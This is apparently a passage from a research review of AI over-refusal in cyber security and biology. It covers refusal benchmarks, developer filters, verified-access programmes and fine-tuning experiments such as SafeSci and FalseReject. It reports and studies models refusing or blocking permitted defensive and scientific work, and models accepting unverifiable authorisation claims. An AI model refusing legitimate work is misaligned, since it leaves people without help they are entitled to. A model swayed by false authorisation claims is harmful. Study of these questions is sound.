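| With an attack-related word | 30.5 |
| Without one | 11.2 |
| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8 |
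| Without one | 11.6 |
| With an attack-related word and a statement of authorisation | 50.0 |
| With an attack-related word only | 28.7 |

Campbell and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that vocabulary is the dominant predictor of refusal. The percentages imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained one of the eleven words, and that these requests account for roughly 37 of the 291 refusals. Almost nine in ten refusals therefore involved none of the words. The 50 per cent in the table seems to rest on about ten requests.

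The researchers also describe requests with and without words such as "exploit" as equivalent in meaning. But the two groups contain different questions, which the researchers sorted by keyword, and a student who writes "exploit" may well be asking for something more sensitive.

The evidence on authorisation is somewhat better, because Campbell and colleagues had a language model remove the statement of authorisation from requests and keep the technical content. Refusals on those tasks fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent. Part of the fall could be chance, since they don't report results from sending the original requests a second time.

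One of their explanations is that models have learned to associate claims of authorisation with attackers, who often make them falsely. This would be a case of missing examples. If most training requests that mention authorisation came from red-teamers pretending to be security staff, and almost none came from real security staff, models would learn to treat the claim itself as a sign of an attack.

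Campbell and colleagues' method of counting refusals probably inflates some of the rates. A program searched the answers for phrases typical of refusals, and three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand. The program marked half of them as refusals and the researchers 35 per cent. Given how often the two agreed, about a third of the answers the program marked were not refusals. One of the phrases was "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about malware is likely to contain. The researchers say the rates are upper bounds but the patterns hold. The second claim is less certain, since this kind of error should be more common for malware analysis than for logs.

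They scored possible predictors of refusal by how often each ranked a refused request above an answered one, where 0.5 is chance. Attack-related words and authorisation together scored 0.57, while a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning scored 0.83. The models were apparently reacting to the general topic, so a defender's request would still resemble the ones models refuse even if it avoided a few words. Campbell and colleagues leave open whether these topics correspond to harmful examples in the training data. They did not add answered requests from real defenders and retrain, which would be a good way to find out.

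### Current models on graded requests

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Leading models refused to help Hugging Face's staff with critical parts of the response, so the staff switched to open-weight models they could run themselves. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) cites this case as a reason to measure how current models treat defenders.

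They collected 430 known vulnerabilities and gave ten models three tasks for each: find and explain the flaw, write a proof of concept (a small demonstration that the flaw is real), and build a working attack. Finding and explaining flaws counted as safe, and building working attacks counted as risky. Three security experts rated the proofs of concept on a four-step scale by how much work would remain to turn each one into an attack. The lower two steps counted as safe.

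The experts averaged more than five years' experience, but two of them gave the same proof of concept the same rating only 52.5 per cent of the time. They agreed on whether it was safe or risky in 82.4 per cent of comparisons. Their overall agreement, a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.615, was higher than the 0.50 that STAR's raters reached on more familiar harms. But if two specialists disagree about the safety of more than one request in six, a training set with one specialist's label per request would contain many contradictions near the boundary between safe and risky.

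The table shows refusals for six of the models. The figures for analysis are calculated from the totals, where these allow it.

| Model | Analysis refused (%) | Lower-risk proofs of concept refused (%) | Higher-risk proofs of concept refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 93 | 76 |
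| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 4 | 13 |
| GLM 5.3 (open-weight) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five of the seven closed models refused every request for a proof of concept or a working attack. Models judging each request separately would be very unlikely to refuse them all, so the developers have probably decided to block this type of work for ordinary users. The evidence is clearest for Astra. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the generally released version reviews code and writes patches but refuses to write proofs of concept, and it behaved almost exactly this way in the test.

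Claude Opus 4.8 refused the lower-risk requests more often than the higher-risk ones, which policy doesn't explain. Filters or an automatic switch to an older model accounted for 99.5 per cent of the closed models' refusals, so the model's own judgement played little part. Opus 4.8 often worked for a long time before it was blocked, and used about 247,000 tokens (fragments of words) on average, whereas Astra's refusals were nearly all immediate. In a long session, a filter has many chances to be triggered by something other than the danger of the final result. The two groups of tasks may also involve different kinds of software.

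Refusals to analyze code are harder to defend than refusals to produce proofs of concept. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* help page lists finding vulnerabilities in one's own source code as something every user can do. Yet Opus 5.5 refused about half of the tasks that only required it to find and explain a flaw in the code provided. In 240 of the 430 tasks, the agent could also interact with a running copy of the software, which may have made the filter more likely to classify the task as an attack.

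Saebo and colleagues then added a sentence or two of context to some of the requests, such as a claim that the user worked on a company's security team or was doing a lab assignment. Three of the five models they tried hardly changed. The share of safe requests that Opus 5.5 accepted fell from 53 per cent to between 37 and 51 per cent, depending on the context. GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer of the risky requests, and in the worst case its refusal rate fell from 55 per cent to 21 per cent.

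Campbell and colleagues want models to take authorisation into account, but a model that accepts whatever users write about themselves will also accept attackers' false claims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions this weakness in Mythos 5.1, which accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does.

### Developers' own tests

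Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Before releasing them in September 2026, Anthropic tested the model as a coding agent on 61 malicious requests and 61 permitted ones that it describes as dual-use or benign, sending each request ten times. The malicious requests included writing malware and software that monitors people without their consent, and the permitted ones included running tools that survey a network and testing websites for vulnerabilities.

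| Model | Dual-use and benign requests not completed (%) | Malicious requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.3 | 83.6 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1.0 | 90.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1.6 | 90.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.1 | 90.7 |

These models look far more helpful to defenders than the Claude models in Saebo and colleagues' test, mainly because Anthropic ran its test without the filters that ordinary users encounter. Its figures cover only trained refusals, which seem to cause few problems for legitimate security work. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones, so the trade-off exists in the trained model too, on a smaller scale.

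The test is small. Mythos 5.1's failures on permitted requests are equivalent to failing one of the 61 requests every time, and the best and worst of the four models in that column differ by less than two requests. Judging by Anthropic's examples, many of the malicious requests also have an obviously bad purpose, so a good score doesn't show that a model handles ambiguous ones well. Anthropic reports dual-use and benign requests together, so readers can't tell whether the failures fall on the dual-use ones.

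Anthropic doesn't say who wrote the 122 requests in its description of the test. Elsewhere in the system card, it says that crowdworkers from data-work platforms help with safety evaluation and adversarial testing, but it doesn't link them to this test. Saebo and colleagues took their material from public vulnerability databases and security competitions, and had specialists rate it. The wording is artificial, but the technical content comes from people who understood the flaws.

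Anthropic's account of its cyber filter is a bit more informative. The company collected a dataset of harmful exchanges, whose source it doesn't specify, and expanded it with artificial attacks and examples from automated red-teamers. The account doesn't mention examples of legitimate defensive work. Anthropic presumably used some, since a filter can't learn to distinguish harmful from legitimate work using only harmful examples, but their number and realism would matter a great deal for defenders.

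Anthropic also writes that it chose "a wider safety margin" because of Fable 5.1's greater cyber skills, and that the filter will keep blocking some harmless or borderline uses while the company works on its accuracy. This supports both the strictness explanation, because Anthropic chose the margin, and the missing-examples explanation, because a more accurate filter would not need such a wide one.

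OpenAI similarly says it trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, and to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. The second measure uses information about the account, which a label on the request's text can't contain.

### Verified access at OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies now relax their safeguards for security professionals who verify their identity. OpenAI set up its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, alongside models such as GPT-5.3-Codex. It trained these models to refuse clearly malicious requests and added automatic monitoring for suspicious activity. It acknowledged that this might affect developers and security professionals while it was still adjusting the system. Users could verify their identity for higher-risk work, and researchers who needed a more permissive model could apply to an invitation-only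 programme.

OpenAI later extended the programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams that protect critical software. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes a version of GPT-5.4 further trained for this group. It refuses legitimate security work less often and can help analyse compiled software without the source code, which malware analysts often have to do. According to TestingCatalog, individuals apply through ChatGPT. For Astra, OpenAI first gave the most advanced functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

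Anthropic's programme has had three tiers since October 2026, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page sets out in detail.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether vulnerabilities are real | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Organisations whose teams do offensive testing | Authorised penetration testing, building attack tools and working attacks | 75 |
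| Specialized Access | Organisations that test systems such as power grids | High-risk testing of critical infrastructure | 25 |

Individuals must show a government identity document and describe their security work. For Red Team Access, an organisation also needs evidence such as professional certifications, accreditation or redacted test reports. In-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic establishes this by checking the applicant, because the text of a request cannot show it. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. Some activities are prohibited in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

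Defense Access covers most of what the students in the competition were refused, but it doesn't help someone who discovers an intrusion and has never applied. Anthropic aims to decide applications within two days. The October version of the page also warns that organisations may not qualify because of their legal environment, or because they mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Approved users may still have some permitted work refused or blocked.

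Anthropic's Claude Security is for customers who only need their own code checked. It uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggest patches, and all customers on the Enterprise plan can use it. Because the task is fixed, users don't make open-ended requests, so there is no need to filter requests by inferred intent.

### Whether verified access supplies specialist examples

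Verified access mostly avoids the need for specialist data. A developer that knows who is asking can relax the filter for that person and leave it unchanged for everyone else. Anthropic keeps data from participants, but the reason it gives is to detect misuse, not to train its models. OpenAI wants participants in its programme to share what they discover, which seems to mean security findings, not requests that its models handled badly.

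Developers do receive some examples from specialists, though. Fintable (2026) published an email in September in which Anthropic's safeguards team invited a programme applicant to report wrong blocks. The team promised to review each case and use the feedback to refine the safeguards. These reports are close to the examples that training data lacks under the missing-examples explanation, since they are real requests that a specialist thinks the model should have answered. OpenAI must also have had examples of legitimate security requests with helpful answers, because it could hardly have trained GPT-5.4-Cyber to refuse less without them. It is unclear whether specialists wrote them.

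But reports of wrong blocks can reveal only over-refusal. An attacker who gets an answer that the filter should have stopped won't report it, so developers have to look for those cases themselves, through monitoring or by hiring specialists to write dangerous requests. Relying on defenders' complaints alone, like adding the textbook questions in the invented example, would fix over-refusal at most.

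## SafeSci and FalseReject: what happens when the missing examples are added

If missing examples are the explanation, adding harmless questions with answers should reduce only over-refusal, and adding dangerous requests with refusals should reduce only under-refusal. Most of the evidence so far compares finished models, but two experiments added examples to the data and tested the same models with and without them. *SafeSci* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) added both kinds of example in seven fields, most of them scientific. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) added only harmless questions, mostly on everyday subjects.

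### How SafeSci made its questions

Zhu and colleagues, most of them at Shanghai AI Lab, built a test set of more than 250,000 questions and a training set of 1.5 million examples. Over 90 per cent came from templates. A language model wrote more than 15,000 templates for 125 tasks, the researchers checked them by hand, and entries from scientific databases filled the blanks. For chemistry they used 14,921 compounds with standard hazard labels, and for biology 74,657 proteins found by searching a database for the word "toxin". For unstructured text such as safety manuals, one AI agent wrote questions whose answers had to be sentences copied from the text, and another checked that they matched.

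Each task counts as either knowledge, which a model should answer correctly, or risk, which it should refuse. First aid after exposure to a chemical is knowledge, and making a pathogen more virulent is risk. Zhu and colleagues assume that a model should not refuse information that anyone can retrieve from public websites or datasets. Their task list adds up to about 110,000 risk examples, or 7 per cent of the training set. Both categories draw on the same hazardous substances, so alarming names appear in both answered and refused questions, which was not the case in the invented training set.

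Some of the labels are questionable, though. The tasks labelled as knowledge include working out how to make a harmful compound from simpler ones and generating the sequence of a toxic protein from a description. A model trained on these examples learns to answer requests that many biosecurity specialists would probably want refused. The summary on *SafeSci*'s conference page describes the work as a step towards AI that advances science without making misuse easier, which is doubtful for these tasks. Other labels may be too cautious, since the published samples of questions to refuse include ones about a common laboratory dye and a heart drug. One chemistry task appears under risk in the overview and under knowledge in the detailed list, and its sample question comes with an answer.

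Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is subjective. The researchers they consulted disagreed strongly about how to classify some queries, much as the security experts in CyberDualEval disagreed about proofs of concept.

The dataset's only cyber security training examples are 5,468 knowledge questions converted from existing tests of threat intelligence. It has no cyber requests for a model to refuse, so it provides no evidence on whether adding such requests to training data would improve refusals.

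### Refusals rose where there were many examples

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned three open models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which their developers had already post-trained. They made one pass through the data using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Refusals of risk questions rose from 31 to 64 per cent in Qwen3-8B, from 26 to 60 in Qwen3-14B and from 41 to 58 in Llama. Accuracy on knowledge questions rose by 9 to 15 points.

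These overall figures don't reflect the large differences between fields. The table shows averages across the three models, and its first column gives the total number of risk examples in the task list.

| Field | Risk examples in training | Risk questions refused, before and after (%) | Knowledge questions answered correctly, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 42,604 | 35 → 81 | 55 → 84 |
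| Materials | 27,067 | 59 → 93 | 70 → 78 |
| Biology | 25,827 | 44 → 90 | 65 → 43 |
| Chemistry | 12,883 | 39 → 84 | 51 → 80 |
| Psychology | 1,019 | 15 → 14 | 65 → 69 |
| Physics | 960 | 24 → 37 | 61 → 55 |
| Engineering | 45 | 19 → 26 | 62 → 62 |

The four fields with more than 10,000 risk examples gained between 33 and 46 points, and the other three gained at most 13. Learning to refuse dangerous chemistry requests evidently did little to make the models refuse requests about weapons manufacture (the engineering risk task) or psychological manipulation. This is the best sign in either experiment that refusals depend on examples from the field in question.

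This evidence isn't conclusive, because the fields differ in other ways too. Physics, psychology and engineering questions come mostly from the AI agents, so the test questions probably resemble the training questions less closely than they do in chemistry, where both come from the same kind of template. Results also vary a lot between models. In physics, Qwen3-14B gained 37 points and Llama lost 4.

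Zhu and colleagues say the dataset strengthens safety without compromising general ability, but all the fine-tuning results they report come from SafeSci's own questions. The gain in chemistry knowledge is also hard to interpret, because it partly reflects practice on the same tasks, some of which are the questionable ones about making harmful compounds.

### Why biology got worse

In biology, the models refused twice as many risk questions after training but answered far fewer knowledge questions correctly. Llama's accuracy fell most, from 75 to 42 per cent. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to over-refusal, and say that their fine-tuning did not explicitly teach the models to tell knowledge from risk. They don't report how often the tuned models refused harmless questions, so some of the decline could come from wrong answers. If refusals alone were responsible, Llama must have started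 refusing at least a third of the harmless biology questions.

A shortage of harmless examples can't explain this. The biology training data contained about 423,000 knowledge examples, or 16 for every risk example. Chemistry had a similar ratio, 23 to 1, and both of its scores improved.

The kind of harmless example may matter more. Nearly half of the biology knowledge examples belong to three tasks about gene and protein sequences, which probably do little to teach a model that it may answer an ordinary question about a virus. Xue and colleagues compared the harmless questions a model refuses with those it answers, and found that the refused ones lie closer, in the model's internal representation, to the harmless wording of the requests it was trained to refuse. A question about how a pathogen spreads would presumably lie close to a refused request about the same pathogen.

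The wording of the refusals is another possible cause. In SafeSci's published samples, the desired response to most of the risk questions is the same one-sentence apology, which says only that the question poses a high safety risk. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) separated the refusals in training data into a stock statement and a reason for refusing. They found that the stock statements made models rely on superficial cues, while training on the reasons alone reduced false refusals and kept safety at a comparable level. SafeSci's apology is almost entirely a stock statement. However, its wording doesn't explain why chemistry, which used the same apology, did so much better.

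*SafeMol* (2026) gives some evidence that models can learn the distinction in chemistry. It paired instructions for generating experimental procedures with both hazardous and harmless molecules, so a model could not decide whether to refuse from the instruction alone or from the fact that a molecule was included. The trained model became safer and still answered legitimate questions about the same hazardous molecules. It also refused some harmless requests, but these refusals were not strongly related to the molecule's similarity to hazardous ones in the training set.

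Over-refusal in biology is not peculiar to the tuned models. Of the biology questions that SafeSci counts as knowledge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 93 per cent, Grok 4.1 with reasoning 89 per cent and GPT-5.2 13 per cent. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), a study of hazardous biology, has a useful measure for such results:

$$\text{refusal selectivity} = 1 - \frac{\text{share of harmless questions refused}}{\text{share of hazardous questions refused}}$$

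A selectivity of 1 means the model refuses only hazardous questions, and 0 means it refuses hazardous and harmless questions equally often. Selectivity calculated from SafeSci's biology figures is 0.83 for GPT-5.2, 0.11 for Grok 4.1 and slightly below zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused 87 per cent of the risk questions.

Claude's 93 per cent refusal rate on SafeSci's biology questions should be interpreted cautiously, because the model also answered 42 per cent of them correctly. Both figures can't be true of the same questions, so they must cover different ones. The accuracy score uses only multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, while the refusal rate probably includes requests to generate sequences, some of which Anthropic may have wanted the model to decline.

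### How FalseReject made harmless questions that look harmful

Zhang and colleagues, at Ohio State University and Amazon, started from eight existing collections of safety prompts. A language model listed the people, places, objects and ideas in each harmful prompt. Another model, the generator, used the list to write a harmless question that sounded as dangerous as possible. A discriminator model then judged whether the question was really unsafe and explained why. The generator used the explanation to try again. The system kept a question only if at least one of four open models refused it and a further model confirmed that it was harmless.

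FalseReject contains about 15,000 training questions and 1,100 test questions, and human annotators checked the test questions. The questions cover 44 categories, from insults and fraud to medical and legal advice. Two categories concern cyber security: hacking and malicious code. None is named for biology or chemistry, and the closest are illegal manufacturing, terrorism and violent crime, which includes poisoning. Because the process starts from harmful prompts that other researchers had already collected, it can't add subjects missing from those collections.

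FalseReject pairs each harmless question with a response rather than with a harmful question. No response refuses outright. Each one points out that the question has a safe and an unsafe reading, answers the safe one in full, explains the concern about the other, and closes with a reminder to be careful.

### What happened to over-refusal and safety

Zhang and colleagues trained five base models, which had learned to continue text but had no safety training, with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on either Tulu 3, a general set of instructions and answers, or OpenThoughts, a set of worked reasoning examples. They then repeated the training with about 1,300 FalseReject examples added to 12,000 general ones.

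The table gives results for the two largest models. A response to a harmless question succeeds if it answers fully or in part. A response to a harmful question succeeds if it refuses, or if it engages with the subject without giving harmful content.

| Model | Training data | Harmless, FalseReject test (%) | Harmless, OR-Bench hard set (%) | Harmful, AdvBench (%) | Harmful, Sorry-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
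| Llama 3 8B | Tulu 3 | 57 | 45 | 100 | 95 |
| Llama 3 8B | Tulu 3 + FalseReject | 99 | 65 | 100 | 96 |
| Llama 3 8B | OpenThoughts | 97 | 98 | 17 | 33 |
| Llama 3 8B | OpenThoughts + FalseReject | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Tulu 3 | 66 | 53 | 100 | 92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Tulu 3 + FalseReject | 99 | 77 | 100 | 95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | OpenThoughts | 97 | 98 | 32 | 44 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | OpenThoughts + FalseReject | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 |

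General ability hardly changed. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, changed by at most about 2 points in any of the five models, and scores on primary-school arithmetic fell by no more than 2.

The gains with Tulu 3 were much larger on FalseReject's own test than on OR-Bench. Llama 3 gained 41 points on the first and 20 on the second. These examples teach a model something about harmless questions in general, but about half of the gain seems to depend on the style of FalseReject's questions and answers. Two of the smaller models have the same OR-Bench results as each other to two decimal places, both before and after training, which is probably a copying mistake.

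These figures are averages over all the categories, so they don't show whether the cyber questions improved as much as the others. If the 1,300 added examples were spread evenly over the categories, only about 60 of them concerned cyber security.

### Only half of the prediction held

The Tulu 3 results are what the missing-examples explanation predicts. Tulu 3 evidently already contains refusals, since models trained on it alone handled nearly every AdvBench request safely. Adding harmless questions reduced over-refusal without changing how safely the models handled harmful requests. By contrast, *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* reports that false refusals rose from 63 to 84 per cent as the share of safety examples in the training data rose from 0 to 40 per cent.

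The OpenThoughts results don't fit this explanation, which implies that harmless examples shouldn't help with under-refusal. Those models had learned to answer almost everything, yet adding harmless questions raised Llama 3's safe responses on AdvBench from 17 to 100 per cent.

This is probably because FalseReject's responses contain more information than a label. Each one also describes the unsafe reading of the question and leaves out details that would help someone who meant it that way, so a model can learn to check for danger without seeing a refused request. This fits Yuan and colleagues' argument for judging answers instead of requests.

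The scoring exaggerates the effect, however. Safe partial answers count as successes on both harmful and harmless questions, and the training teaches models to give such answers. A model that discussed both a harmful and a harmless reading of every question would score 100 per cent on both measures, even if it couldn't tell harmful questions from harmless ones. That may be acceptable for a chatbot asked about everyday crime, but in virology or chemistry the supposedly safe part of an answer can contain the dangerous detail, and it takes a specialist to notice.

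Adding FalseReject improved resistance to attacks only slightly. The strongest attack tried on Qwen 2.5 7B succeeded 87 per cent of the time when the model was trained on Tulu 3 alone and 84.5 per cent when it was trained on both datasets.

If the explanation were complete, SafeSci should have fixed both failures, because it added both kinds of example. It fixed both on its own tests in medicine and chemistry, but not in biology. Zhu and colleagues didn't train a version on risk examples alone or on knowledge examples alone, so it's unclear which examples caused which change. Similarly, FalseReject has no version that pairs the same questions with plain answers, which would separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the responses.

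### What nobody has tried yet

Neither experiment added requests written by specialists. SafeSci's questions use specialist material, including chemical structures written as strings of symbols, but they aren't phrased as a practitioner would phrase them. One published sample gives two quite different substances the name methanol. A model could also learn to refuse by recognising the wording of the risk templates, another surface cue. Zhu and colleagues kept the entries in the training and test versions of each task separate, but nearly all the tasks appear in both sets.

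Running the tuned models on another group's questions would have been a simple check. Shanghai AI Lab had used SOSBench's biology requests the year before, and an improvement on those would have been much stronger evidence than an improvement on SafeSci.

The tuned models have at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial models. A larger model may need fewer examples to learn the distinction, because it already has more knowledge of the underlying science, but neither experiment shows this. Fine-tuning changes trained refusals but not filters. Some commercial filters are also trained on generated examples, so whether those examples resemble real expert-level requests matters beyond these small models.

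As of October 2026, no published study seems to vary the share or source of specialist-written examples and measure the effect on refusals. *Residual Stream Analysis* varies only the share of general safety data. *Mark, Don't Erase* works with hazardous biology and checks whether refusals spread to harmless virology, but it compares training methods using the same refusal examples.

A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same number of dangerous biology requests, written by generalists for one copy and by specialists for the other. Both copies would also train on the same harmless questions close to the boundary. Researchers would then test them on prompts from a separate group of specialists, such as BioTIER's. If the missing-examples explanation is right, the copy trained on specialists' requests should refuse more of the dangerous prompts, and the two should do about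 equally well on the harmless ones. The training would cost little, since the models in these two experiments needed at most eight graphics processors. The specialists' time would be the expensive part, and the resulting dataset would be too dangerous to publish.

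## OpenAI: from hired specialists to training on the answer

OpenAI hired the kind of specialists that Anthropic's 2022 project lacked, first to test its models and later to help write tests and rules about biology. In 2025 it also changed its training so that the model learns from a score on its answer. Previously, the model learned mainly whether to comply with a request or refuse it. If the new method works for technical subjects, developers may need fewer specialist-written requests than the missing-examples explanation implies.

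### GPT-4 and its outside specialists

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI had more than 50 experts try to make it misbehave. Their fields included cyber security, biological risk and international security. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that some high-risk areas "require niche expertise to evaluate". Ganguli and colleagues had run into this problem with crowdworkers a year earlier.

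OpenAI used the experts' recommendations and data in its safeguards, and some of this work reached the training data. In the one example it gives, OpenAI collected additional data to make GPT-4 better at refusing requests about how to synthesise dangerous chemicals. An early version had given one expert the steps, and the release version refused the same request.

Specialists have contributed to at least one large developer's refusal training since 2023. OpenAI withheld the details of its datasets, citing competition and safety, so outsiders can't tell how much they contributed. The one published request is openly about making a dangerous chemical at home, in language meant for non-experts. A generalist would have recognised it as harmful. It isn't evidence that the data covered requests phrased the way a chemist would phrase them.

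The experts were more clearly useful as judges of GPT-4's answers. They found that its answers about unconventional weapons were often vague or impractical, that longer answers contained more errors, and that wrong answers often looked persuasive.

OpenAI also had GPT-4 grade replies during training. Using a written rubric, it sorted each reply into one of four types: a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in a poor style, disallowed content, or a safe answer. Training rewarded refusals on a list of prompts that asked for harmful content and answers on a list of prompts known to be harmless, so the reward depended on which list the prompt came from as well as on the reply. OpenAI included the harmless prompts to fix over-refusal, such as an early version's refusal to say where to find cheap cigarettes.

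### Pairing biologists with red-teamers

By June 2025, OpenAI expected its next models to be able to give novices meaningful help in creating biological threats. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), people with master's degrees and doctorates in biology had helped create and validate its evaluation data. Evaluation data measure a model rather than train it, so this doesn't show that the biologists' requests reached the refusal training data. The same post describes training models to handle dual-use requests but doesn't identify who wrote the examples.

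OpenAI also says that most expert red-teamers know little about biological risk and may not be able to judge whether an answer is harmful, while most biologists have no experience of exploiting a model's weaknesses. It used both groups for different parts of the testing and paired them in teams for the most sophisticated work. FORTRESS, by comparison, relied on skilled red-teamers without deep knowledge of the subject.

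The company also says that its default for the general public intentionally errs on the side of caution. Its models would give high-level information on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering but withhold step-by-step instructions and help with failed experiments. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that detecting harmful use correctly 99 per cent of the time would not be enough, and that the company needed something close to perfection. A developer with that standard will accept many mistaken refusals, however good its training data are.

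### Three grades of biological content

A month later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run programs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) sets out a three-part scheme for biological content, which the company used to train the model and build its filters. The table uses the traffic-light colours that Nikki Teran, a consultant at the security organisation Nuclear Threat Initiative, gave the scheme in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*.

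| Category | What it covers | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponisation (red) | Help with weapons work that is unlikely to have a legitimate use | Refuse |
| High-risk dual use (yellow) | Meaningful help with designing, modifying, growing or deploying a self-replicating agent, even for a vaccine | Give no detailed, actionable help |
| Low-risk dual use (green) | General explanations that would not equip someone for laboratory work | Usually answer |

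The scheme resembles BioTIER's three sets of prompts. It also makes some over-refusal official policy, because the yellow category includes vaccine research. OpenAI planned to give vetted institutions detailed answers in that category, much as it later did for verified security professionals. Teran asked how that programme would balance legitimate research against security, a question OpenAI had not yet settled.

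Specialists shaped the scheme by mapping how someone might turn a known respiratory virus into a weapon. OpenAI and outside biosecurity experts listed dozens of techniques and marked as critical the steps that an attacker could not skip and where an AI model would be a central help. OpenAI kept the list private.

Sixteen red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety then tried to get dangerous content from the agent. They submitted 110 sets of conversations that they considered unsafe and 69 that they thought safe but worth a second look. Of those 69, 25 were cases of over-refusal. Under rubrics that followed the map, 16 of the 179 submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. For each one, the company either fixed the problem or decided that its rules allowed the content.

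OpenAI reused the red-teamers' difficult prompts to test the model without its filters.

| Test prompts | o4-mini, unsafe answers (%) | ChatGPT agent, unsafe answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by red-teamers with biosafety-relevant doctorates | 22.1 | 12.1 |
| Borderline and high-risk prompts resembling real use | 9.5 | 3.1 |

The agent gave unsafe answers about four times as often to the specialists' prompts as to other prompts. Thin coverage would produce such a gap, but so would the specialists' skill at attacking models, since they were trying to make the agent fail. A comparison with equally skilled red-teamers from other fields would separate the two explanations.

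The filters used a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology, then a reasoning model to decide which category of the scheme each response belonged to. To test the reasoning model, biologists labelled a set of hard cases, including ones that an earlier version had missed. The model caught 84 per cent of the content it should have caught, but about 35 per cent of what it flagged was acceptable. OpenAI had tuned the filters to miss little, accepting that they would block some safe uses.

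It also acknowledges that its rules may conflict with experts' assessments, because experts don't fully agree about dual-use work. It considers mistaken refusals the more likely error because its policy is conservative.

### Why a label on the request fails

The second-stage filter checked the model's answers before they were sent, but most refusal training was still based on the user's request. In August 2025, Yuan and colleagues described OpenAI's replacement for this training, called safe completion.

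Their main example is the pair of requests for the same technical information that o3 treated in opposite ways. Both are about setting off a pyrotechnic material from a distance. In a summary for the general public, Yuan and colleagues simplify this to a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The model answered the request that reads like an engineering exercise, giving specific figures and recommended parts, and refused the one that asks more directly how to do it.

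In its reasoning before each reply, o3 treated the first request as a calculation, but identified the subject of the second as a possible explosive or incendiary device and cited its policy against such help. The knowledge and the rule were therefore available in both cases, but o3 used them only when the wording was more suspicious.

If the problem is missing examples, the remedy would be to add requests like the first one, paired with refusals. Yuan and colleagues think no label is right for such a dual-use request, because either a professional preparing a display or someone building a bomb might ask it.

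OpenAI's earlier policy had made the problem worse by basing refusals on how a request looked. Models had to refuse requests that sought, or too closely resembled, advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new policy, refusal depends on whether the response would make harmful action materially easier, through step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, sensitive data or ideas. For example, a model may describe car thieves' common methods in broad terms, but not in usable detail. The one exception is that a model should decline to give even general information if the user states an intention to cause harm.

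### How safe completion works

The training has two stages. In the first, a reasoning model receives a request and the written policy for that category of request, and produces reasoning and an answer. Another model with access to the policy discards unsafe answers. In the second, OpenAI trains the new model on the request, reasoning and answer without the policy text, so that it learns to recall the rules unprompted. The examples show three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives.

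The second stage is reinforcement learning, where the score for each answer is

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $s$ is safety and $h$ is helpfulness, both between 0 and 1. An answer that follows the policy completely gets $s = 1$, a severe violation gets $s = 0$, and minor violations fall in between. Helpfulness can be direct, when the answer does what the user asked, or indirect, when it offers a safe alternative or a well-explained refusal.

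The effect is easiest to see with invented scores for four replies to a dual-use question about a laboratory method.

| Reply | $h$ | $s$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete protocol | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Protocol with some details left out | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| General explanation of the method | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| One-line refusal | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The complete protocol and the one-line refusal both get no reward, so the model learns to give the most useful answer the policy allows. Nobody has to decide whether the person asking is a researcher or an attacker.

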